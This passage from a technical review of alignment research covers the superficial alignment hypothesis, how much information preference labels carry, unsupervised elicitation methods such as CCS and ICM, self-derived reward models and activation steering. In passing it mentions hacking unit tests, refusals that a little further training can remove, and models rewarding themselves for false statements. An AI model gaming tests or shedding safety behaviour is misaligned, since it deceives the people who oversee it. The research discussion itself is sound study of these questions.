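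Fine-tuning can therefore teach new facts and improve a skill. How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on its wording. Raghavendra and colleagues take it to include the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best possible performance, but Zhou and colleagues had written only that a small set could tune a model "sufficiently". The experiments also used worked solutions for training, with no human comparisons, so they show that some skills need plenty of data, but not that the data has to be human feedback.

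### Changing only the last layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is shallow. They call knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only its last layer, the one that produces the next-token probabilities. Such a change can make some words more likely than others, but it can't alter how the earlier layers process the text.

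They started with the base version of Llama 2 and trained an adjustment to its last layer, leaving every other layer as it was. The aim was to match the next-token probabilities of the chat version as closely as possible. For the model with 7 billion weights, they report these results:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Mathematics solved | Unsafe-response score (lower is better) | True and informative answers |
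|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 0.07 | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.84 | 42% |
| Base with new last layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 66% |
| Chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 68% |

The new last layer recovered all of the chat version's safety on this test, nearly all of its truthfulness and about half of its improvement in mathematics. In the 13-billion-weight model, it recovered about two-thirds of the improvement in truthfulness. Refusing harmful requests therefore looks like the most superficial part of alignment, which may be one reason a little further training can remove it.

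The row for LIMA shows that, after training on the 1,000 examples, the model gave more unsafe responses than the base model. A helpful style does not make a model harmless, and the 13 refusals in the data were too few to compensate. URIAL did far better on safety with written instructions and a single example of how to handle a harmful request.

Chen and colleagues also give an example of what the last layer can't supply. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the adjusted model set out the same steps as the chat model and got every subtotal right. It then added 204, 160 and 330 and wrote 894, while the chat model wrote the correct total, 694. Lin and colleagues' method would count this as one shifted token in a long response, even though it made the final answer wrong.

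The experiment shows where a model can store the results of alignment training, but not that a developer could get them without feedback. The new last layer learned from a chat model that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons.

### The shortest program that does the job

By this stage, some researchers were measuring superficiality by counting training examples, some by counting changed weights, and others by testing whether a prompt was enough. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes the bit as a common unit.

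They define a task T as a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores every output. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

For solving 90% of school mathematics problems, this program would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation. Now suppose the program may also use a pretrained model's weights, written θ, without counting them towards its length:

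C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a maximum program length or a minimum score, but plot the two quantities against each other.

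Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The researchers built three kinds, all of them Python scripts, and did not count standard software libraries:

- A data program contains some training examples, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- A parameter program contains a small set of extra weights, already trained, and attaches them to the model.
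- A prompt program contains a few examples or instructions, and puts them before each question.

Data and prompt programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Text that resembles what the model has learned takes few bits, so the measure counts mainly the information that the examples add.

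The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions with checkable conditions. On mathematics, the pretrained models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), more than half of which was the script itself, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about the size of one image from the standard ImageNet picture collection, raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

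Prompts were usually the best of the very short programs. Training examples did best at medium lengths, and extra weights scored highest at the greatest lengths. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis therefore cover different ranges of program length on the same curve.

This gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues an answer to the earlier objections. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance keeps rising with more data, which is to be expected if a short program can reach a good score but higher scores require longer ones. The new last layer in Chen and colleagues' test makes a long program with a poor score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a last layer can extract.

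The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis more modest. The hypothesis no longer implies that alignment teaches only style, since a short program might improve reasoning too. It doesn't concern values either. To avoid confusion with alignment in the safety sense, the researchers write about "adapting" models to tasks, and none of their three tasks measures honesty or harm.

### What post-training changes

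Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Pretraining made the largest difference to how well a model could do. The best program got the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 67.6% on mathematics with pretrained weights, but no program got it above 1.1% with random weights.

But the pretrained model needed fairly long programs to reach its best score, about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for instructions. For post-trained models, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score, which for SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions.

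Supporters of the hypothesis can point out that high scores were within reach of a three-megabyte program as soon as pretraining ended, and that three megabytes is tiny next to the terabytes of pretraining text. Critics can reply that this is little use to somebody typing a question, who supplies only a few hundred bytes. Post-training has to supply the rest beforehand, and for Olmo 3 it took some 45 billion tokens. Both are right, because they mean different things by "already in the model". Supporters mean that a good score is available in principle, and critics mean that it takes little work to bring out.

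The contrast may be smaller than the longest program in the study suggests. On mathematics, pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's 3 billion weights, so the program was apparently a complete new set of weights. But those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 4 megabytes. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should reach much the same score, so megabytes are probably a fairer estimate than gigabytes for this task.

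Developers had included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction benchmark when they post-trained these models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why shorter programs sufficed after post-training.

### How much information the labels carry

Human feedback can also be measured in bits. A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, which may have cost Meta between $7 million and $28 million, carry at most 1.4 million bits, or 175 kilobytes. That is only slightly larger than the program that brought Olmo 3 to 78.4% on mathematics.

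The real figure is lower because labellers make mistakes. If they are right 84% of the time, as the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors suggested, and their errors are independent, each label carries about 0.37 bits of information about which response is better, for a total of about 64 kilobytes. The labellers' ratings of how much better the chosen response was would add a little.

The text of the pairs carries much more information than the labels. Llama 2's comparisons average 800 tokens each, or about 1.1 billion tokens in total. Even if a model could compress them to one bit per token, they would take up 140 megabytes, 800 times as much as the labels. Some of this information is not new to the model, which could regenerate responses it had written itself. But people wrote the prompts, which show what users ask for.

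LIMA's dataset is also larger by this measure than its 1,000 examples make it seem. The examples contain about 750,000 tokens. At two bits per token, they would take up about 188 kilobytes, slightly more than all of Llama 2's labels. A demonstration carries far more information than a comparison, so a thousand demonstrations and a million comparisons differ less in information than in number.

Llama 2 cannot have learned much about the world from so few bits, which supports the idea that preference labels mostly select among things the model can already do. The labels may still be necessary, just as a four-digit PIN carries only about 13 bits but is needed to get into a bank account.

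Program length, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure it, also excludes the data and trial runs used to find the program. Their parameter programs, for instance, came from training on full datasets, which for mathematics held 395,000 examples. Similarly, a developer might need a million comparisons to discover which 100 kilobytes of changes people prefer. The developer could do without the comparisons only if something else, such as what the model has already learned about good answers, picked out the same changes.

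## The view that a model can label its own training data

Preference labels carry little information, and a pretrained model may already have most of it. If so, it could supply the labels itself. Asking a base model directly which of two answers is better often works badly, so researchers have looked for labels that fit together across many questions, since correct labels should fit together better than most incorrect ones. They call this unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it has learned without any outside labels.

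### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the simplest such pattern, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs a set of yes-or-no questions but not the answers. CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations at the last token of each text, then fits a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

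The two texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily learn to detect that instead. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts.

If the probe gives the "yes" text probability p⁺ and the "no" text probability p⁻, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

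The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes low confidence and is zero only if the probe gives one of the texts a probability of zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The first term is still needed because a probe that called every text false would have a confidence loss of 0, but its consistency loss would be 1.

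Swapping the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.9 leaves the loss at 0.05. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment agreed better with the gold labels, which researchers treat as correct. They also describe how one could, in principle, identify the true group without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, ranging from review sentiment to commonsense reasoning. Its averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers, corrected for any general lean towards one answer. Probes trained on gold labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers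 and those probes. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were, and a CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would work even when a model's output was wrong. They put incorrectly answered questions before each prompt, which reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but left the CCS probe's accuracy above 82%. However, they noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the misleading answers.

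CCS works only if the model evaluates whether a text is true while processing it, and if a simple probe can read the result. Burns and colleagues write that it isn't clear when this happens. Many other features also flip between "yes" and "no", so a probe that tracked what most people would say could be just as consistent and confident as one that tracked the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains this problem in terms of salience, which is how readily a concept stands out as the one that organises a set of examples. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, between "yes" and "no", but the next most salient difference may not be between true and false.

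### Labels that predict one another

A stricter test is whether the labels on different questions support one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method based on this test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and Jiaxin Wen had led the 2024 study in which RLHF made models' mistakes harder to spot.

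Suppose a prompt contains a dozen sums, each marked true or false, and the mark on one of them is missing. If the other marks follow the rules of arithmetic, a language model can predict the missing one. If they are random, it can't. ICM uses this to score a whole set of labels. For each example, it puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to this example's label. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the dataset D:

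P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The sum is always zero or less, and it is closest to zero when the model predicts every label with confidence.

One way to make labels predictable is to give every example the same one. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, I(D), using simple rules that a person supplies. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, for example, and response A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

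U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements to label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check other programs, and hacking them means passing them without doing the work. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities, so those in this table are invented. The table uses natural logarithms and α = 1.

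| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the other three (invented) | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The all-true set is the most predictable, but it contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice. Calling both honesty and hacking harmless scores badly because neither judgement helps to predict the other. The completely reversed set is harder to exclude because it follows a consistent rule, "more harmful". It scores lower only because the word "harmless" in the statements makes the model expect the opposite labels. ICM depends on that link between a description and a concept, but CCS doesn't use this link.

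### From random labels to a training set

With two possible labels per example, 2,000 examples have 2^2000 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM instead builds up one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, usually one that stands in some logical relation to those it has already labelled. It may also return to an old one.
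3. It gives this example whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
4. If that creates a contradiction, it tries every permitted combination of labels for the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T) and otherwise undoes it.

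T is a "temperature", a term from simulated annealing, a search method modelled on slowly cooling metal. It starts at 10 and falls following the formula 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), where n is the number of steps so far. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about 2% at the thousandth. Early on, the search can accept a worse set of labels to escape a bad start, and later it mostly accepts improvements.

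The random labels give the model some idea of the task's format. Wen and colleagues found that starting with none led to nearly random results, while labelling the whole dataset at random often left the search stuck. The repair in step 4 is also necessary, because maximising the score alone left many contradictions in practice. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, which makes the penalty for a contradiction small. In the invented example, the all-true set would then score higher (−14.3) than the correct set (−21.1). The repair lets a correct new label overturn an older wrong one instead of being rejected for contradicting it.

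Each label took two to four steps on average. After the search, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the labels or put them into a prompt as examples.

### How the labels compare with people's

Wen and colleagues used base versions of Llama 3.1 on three tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model judged whether a proposed solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, it judged which of two responses to a request was more helpful and harmless. They trained on between 2,048 and 2,560 examples per task. These were the accuracies on new examples:

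| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | not available |
| Individual people | not tested | not tested | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| CCS probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on two tasks and beat single human annotators by 2.5 points on the third, Alpaca. Each Alpaca training pair had one annotator's label, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. The researchers write that the results seemed "too good to be true". They reran the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them repeated the work with separate code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

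The TruthfulQA result still has a problem because the experiment's consistency rule for this dataset used the gold labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Any two answers to a question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London and Saint Petersburg, which share a gold label. Once a model labels London false, which is easy, the rule makes it label Saint Petersburg false too, which would be harder to work out otherwise. The mathematics and Alpaca results don't have this flaw, since their rules use only the answers.

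The comparison with CCS also mixes a difference in objective with a difference in what is trained. ICM's labels train the whole model, whereas CCS fits only a simple probe to the model's activations. When Shrivastava and colleagues applied the idea of mutual predictability to a probe, the probe did about as well as CCS. They suggest that both objectives reward a wide separation between the two groups. Much of ICM's advantage may therefore come from using the model itself to judge new examples.

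To test a task that models do better than people, Wen and colleagues showed a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. The model was right about 80% of the time with either ICM or gold labels, but showed much less of this ability when its prompts contained human labels. This is the clearest example of the method's intended use, which is to supervise models on tasks that people can't judge well. However, the task still had definite answers, which the bloggers had supplied.

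To test whether the method works because Llama tolerates wrong labels, Wen and colleagues introduced random errors into gold labels until they were no more accurate than ICM's. The model did substantially worse with these labels than with ICM's. ICM's mistakes evidently fit the model's own pattern of judgement, which makes them easier to train on but also systematic, and nothing in the procedure would reveal them.

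Starting from eight labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later. Removing the ban on contradictions made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, Llama with 8 billion weights fell somewhat short of gold labels, while the version with 70 billion matched them. ICM can't find a preference unrelated to anything the model associates with quality, and it did no better than chance when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun.

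### An assistant trained on its own labels

The largest test used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Real assistant conversations can run to thousands of tokens, so only a few fit into a prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the search. The base model first labels every pair by itself, and where two labels conflict, the researchers keep the more confident one. They then divide the data into groups and, for each group, fine-tune a model on the others and use it to relabel that group. They merge the new labels and repeat. With ten groups, each round takes ten training runs, whereas leaving out one example at a time would take thousands.

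They applied this to 5,000 pairs of responses with a single description of the task: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train an assistant through reinforcement learning on 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following. For comparison, they trained a second reward model and assistant in the same way with Anthropic's human labels.

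The two assistants scored equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than from people, so there is some doubt about what they measure.

The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with known preferences, was less favourable to ICM:

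- With Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5,000 pairs, ICM's labels produced a slightly better reward model than human labels.
- With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels produced a better reward model on average. On two difficult parts of the test it was right 66% of the time, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing.
- With only 512 human labels, both models did worse than they did with 5,000 ICM labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet.

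ICM's accuracy rose from 69% to 79% with the stronger model, but accuracy with human labels rose more. Wen and colleagues expect the order to reverse once models are far better than people at the task. On ordinary assistant data, the step from Haiku to Sonnet went the other way.

The human-supervised baseline was also small, at 5,000 labels. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at $5–20, so that many would cost between $25,000 and $100,000. Meta collected about 280 times as many for Llama 2. The experiment shows that a model's own labels can replace a few thousand human ones, but not that they could replace a full programme of data collection.

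*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a separate, earlier experiment with a more one-sided result. It involved a reward model built from Claude 3 Haiku and an assistant built from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unsupervised reward model was more accurate than its human-supervised counterpart, and a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the unsupervised assistant. That version of ICM relied on examples in a prompt, so it couldn't handle long inputs.

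### A cheaper way to label

ICM needs a lot of computation. Each time it tries a label, it recalculates the probability of every label already chosen, so labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 passes through the model. That is about 33,000 passes for 256 examples and 12.5 million for 5,000. Shrivastava and colleagues report that labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-weight Llama took hours on four H200 processors.

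They also couldn't reproduce the published results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached 65% and drifted back to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires gold labels.

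Shrivastava and colleagues then looked for which parts of ICM make it effective. Their best simple method, called consistent bootstrapping, first asks the base model to label some examples without help. Where answers contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident in. Eight of these labelled examples, half true and half false, go into a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch. After another check for contradictions, 128 of the new labels go into the final prompt. Because the method never rescores old labels, the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Labelling 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes.

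With prompting, consistent bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap between a base model given no examples and one given many gold-labelled examples. Fine-tuning the model on its own labels, alternating between labelling and training, recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap. ICM's elaborate scoring and annealing therefore seem less important than reusing predictions and removing contradictions.

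The experiments also showed that accuracy on some of the benchmarks depends little on correct labels. Prompts with entirely random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of what several gold labels achieved. The examples help mainly by showing the model the format, so matching the accuracy of gold labels in such a prompt is almost no evidence that the labels are good. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached 68% with gold labels. Part of the original gap came from a stray space at the end of Wen and colleagues' prompts. Llama tends to predict numbers instead of words after such a space, and removing it improved the starting accuracy.

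The gap between gold labels and unsupervised methods grew with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 training examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. Their unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing, while some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. They think the larger runs with gold labels teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that skills keep improving with more examples. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this scale.

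The conditions were also favourable. The datasets were balanced, every question had an objective answer, and no other concept was more salient than the right one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., March 2026) reported that no technique tested did reliably well on harder datasets.

### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the odd fact that a model can become more accurate by training on its own answers. The explanation is based on regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that training doesn't just memorise the examples. If a developer has a few gold labels and many unlabelled questions, countless sets of answers to the unlabelled questions will fit the gold labels. The theory favours the set that can be described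 in the fewest bits using the pretrained model.

They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each answer is conditioned on those before it, and −χ is the number of bits needed to store the whole set. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of their programs in the same way.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it and divide evenly between mustard and something else for burgers, and between ketchup and something else for fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are therefore each more popular than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%, but only 17.5% of people choose both. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately therefore gives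 a less likely combination than mayonnaise on both.

ICM conditions each answer on all the others, not only on the earlier ones, and this can change the result. Suppose that 1% of people use mayonnaise on both, and the other four combinations have 24.75% each. Either mayonnaise answer still predicts the other perfectly, so the pair's mutual predictability is 0, the highest possible score, compared with −2 for mustard and ketchup. But the mayonnaise pair has lower coherence, at −6.64 compared with −2.01. Mutual predictability can therefore favour answers that predict one another well but that very few people give. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree.

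They use Gibbs sampling to find coherent answers. The model first answers every question, then repeatedly answers a randomly chosen question again, given all its other current answers. They show that debate between two copies of a model is a special case with two questions, and that simple bootstrapping approximates Gibbs sampling as long as the sampling stays close to the model's own probabilities. Unlike ICM, Gibbs sampling also works for open-ended answers.

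The central result is a limit on how far accuracy on the N questions with gold labels can differ from accuracy on all questions:

gap ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. More coherent answers and more gold labels both tighten it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior (the initial distribution over answers) closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available.

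The proof assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total. This is exactly true of ideal Bayesian reasoning but only roughly true of language models, and nobody has established how large the error can be. Qiu and colleagues reply that their sampling procedure doesn't need the assumption to hold exactly.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. If each of 2,560 true-or-false answers has probability 0.9 given those before it, encoding them all takes about 389 bits. With 1,000 gold labels and δ at 5%, the formula then guarantees only that the gap is below 63 percentage points. Such bounds are often loose, and the theory may still be right about which answers to prefer. But it requires some gold labels, and for purely unsupervised methods the researchers offer only a conjecture.

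The theory also assumes much of what is in dispute. A pretrained model closely approximates the text people write, including their misconceptions. The experiments are supposed to settle whether it approximates the correct answers equally well. Qiu and colleagues themselves say that self-improvement succeeds when the prior is close to the source of the correct answers, so a model with a coherent but mistaken view of a subject would not improve by becoming more coherent.

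### Rewards from a model's own token scores

ICM generates labels and then trains a reward model on them. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both steps are unnecessary because every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model.

Their argument starts with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. It then turns to inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an expert's choices and infers what reward the expert was pursuing. One version of it looks for a function Q that estimates the present and future reward of each choice, and selects the Q that makes the expert's choices most probable. Next-token prediction does the same with logits, since it makes the writer's actual choice of token as probable as possible. If the writers are the experts, the logits are a valid Q.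 The reward for adding token a to text s is then

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the token, s′ is the text with the token added, V is the expected future reward, which follows from the logits, and α is a scale. Over a full response, each V cancels against the next, which leaves

r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the method ranks responses only by the probability the model assigns them. Every extra token lowers that probability or leaves it unchanged, and the ranking therefore tends to favour short responses.

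Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training on this reward with α at 1 raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer rises to 69% with β at 1 and to 99% with β at 0.1. The right answer would have gained just as much if it had started out ahead. Training on this reward makes the model favor its most likely answers more strongly but adds no new information. Li and colleagues prove that a second round would change nothing.

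They also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward can reduce error. When a model imitates experts one token at a time, its small mistakes build up, and the upper bound on its total shortfall grows with the square of the response's length. After training on the reward, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the experts chose their words almost optimally for the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this among the theory's conditions. The assumption may suit carefully chosen demonstrations, but it is hard to defend for much of the web.

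The model also has to match the experts closely. Another of Li and colleagues' theorems bounds the error in predicted preferences, but for a 500-token response the bound is informative only if the model's probability for every token is within about 0.4% of the experts'.

The reward did better in experiments than one would expect from the theory alone. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, it picked the preferred response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best alternative that needed no training. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but was only slightly better than chance on mathematics (56.7%) and coding (53.2%). These results came from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which had already been through post-training, so they can't show that pretraining alone supplied the reward.

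Because probabilities depend on the prompt, an instruction can change what the reward favours. The reward matched academic users' preferences 76.9% of the time with an instruction written for them, but 30.4% of the time on the same pairs with one written for entertainment.

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Some of the gain may come from staying on task. In the example they give, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. The result also calls for caution because, as Wen and colleagues note, Qwen models improve on such benchmarks even when the rewards are random. Later research has still built on the derivation, including *LC-ERD* (2026), which uses it to reward individual steps of reasoning.

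### What people still supply

None of these researchers claims that people can leave the process entirely. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that match its training data, and suggest occasionally correcting it with a small amount of high-quality human feedback.

For ICM, Wen and colleagues propose that people write a constitution, a set of principles for the model to follow. The model would label which of two responses better follows each principle, and developers would train the reward model on those labels. People would then have to check, perhaps with help from other models, that the model was interpreting the principles as they intended. Wen and colleagues explain in the June 2025 post that developers still need a description or constitution because the method gives them only limited control over how the model turns out.

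People also contribute in ways that are easier to overlook. In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, they chose the 5,000 pairs, supplied the rule about contradictions and wrote the eleven-word sentence that defined the task. Because that sentence replaced 5,000 separate human judgements, the model had to decide what "harmless" meant in each pair. Someone would have to read many of its labels to find out how it had decided.

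## The view that preferences can be set by editing a model's representations

When a model labels its own data, developers still have to train it on the labels. Representation editing is meant to avoid that training too, by strengthening the model's internal pattern for helpfulness or honesty while it writes, without changing its weights.

### Directions in a model's activations

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for honesty, the more strongly the model represents the text as honest. Some concepts may need several directions, which together span a subspace.

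The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for texts that show the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and average (4, 3) for honest texts and (1, −1) for dishonest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, w = (0.6, 0.8).

Now suppose the model produces the activation h = (2, 1) while writing a reply. Its component along w is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A developer can change this component in either direction:

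- Adding 5w gives (5, 5), whose component along w is 7.
- Subtracting 2w gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along w is 0.

The later layers use the edited numbers, so the model assigns different probabilities to possible next tokens. The developer repeats the edit for every token. Researchers call this method steering.

The edit can also affect other concepts. If the first number alone encoded formality, adding 5w would raise formality from 2 to 5, and the replies would become more formal as well as more honest.

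### AlignEZ

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, introduced AlignEZ, which finds such directions without human labels. Adila (2025), in *Alignment, Simplified*, summarises the current version, from February 2025. The method works as follows:

1. For each query, the base model describes what a good answer should be like, in the role of a helpful assistant. It then does the same in the role of a bad one. The current version fits the roles to the task, such as "creative" and "dull and boring" for writing.
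2. The model answers the query twice, following each description in turn. This gives a preferred and a dispreferred response.
3. AlignEZ records the activations for all the responses and looks for helpful and harmful directions. The first version took the main direction of the helpful activations, and used Contrast-Consistent Search to find the harmful one. The current version can use several directions of each kind.
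4. While the model generates text, AlignEZ edits its activations at every token. The first version chose the layers where the two kinds of response were easiest to separate.

If x is an activation and θ a direction, the edit is

x ← x − (⟨x, θ_harm⟩ / ⟨θ_harm, θ_harm⟩) θ_harm

x ← x + (⟨x, θ_help⟩ / ⟨θ_help, θ_help⟩) θ_help

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first line removes the harmful component, and the second doubles the helpful one. If x = (2, 1), θ_harm = (1, 0) and θ_help = (0.6, 0.8), the first line gives (0, 1) and the second gives (0.48, 1.64). The second line brings back a harmful component of 0.48 because the two directions aren't at right angles. It also has no effect when the helpful component is zero.

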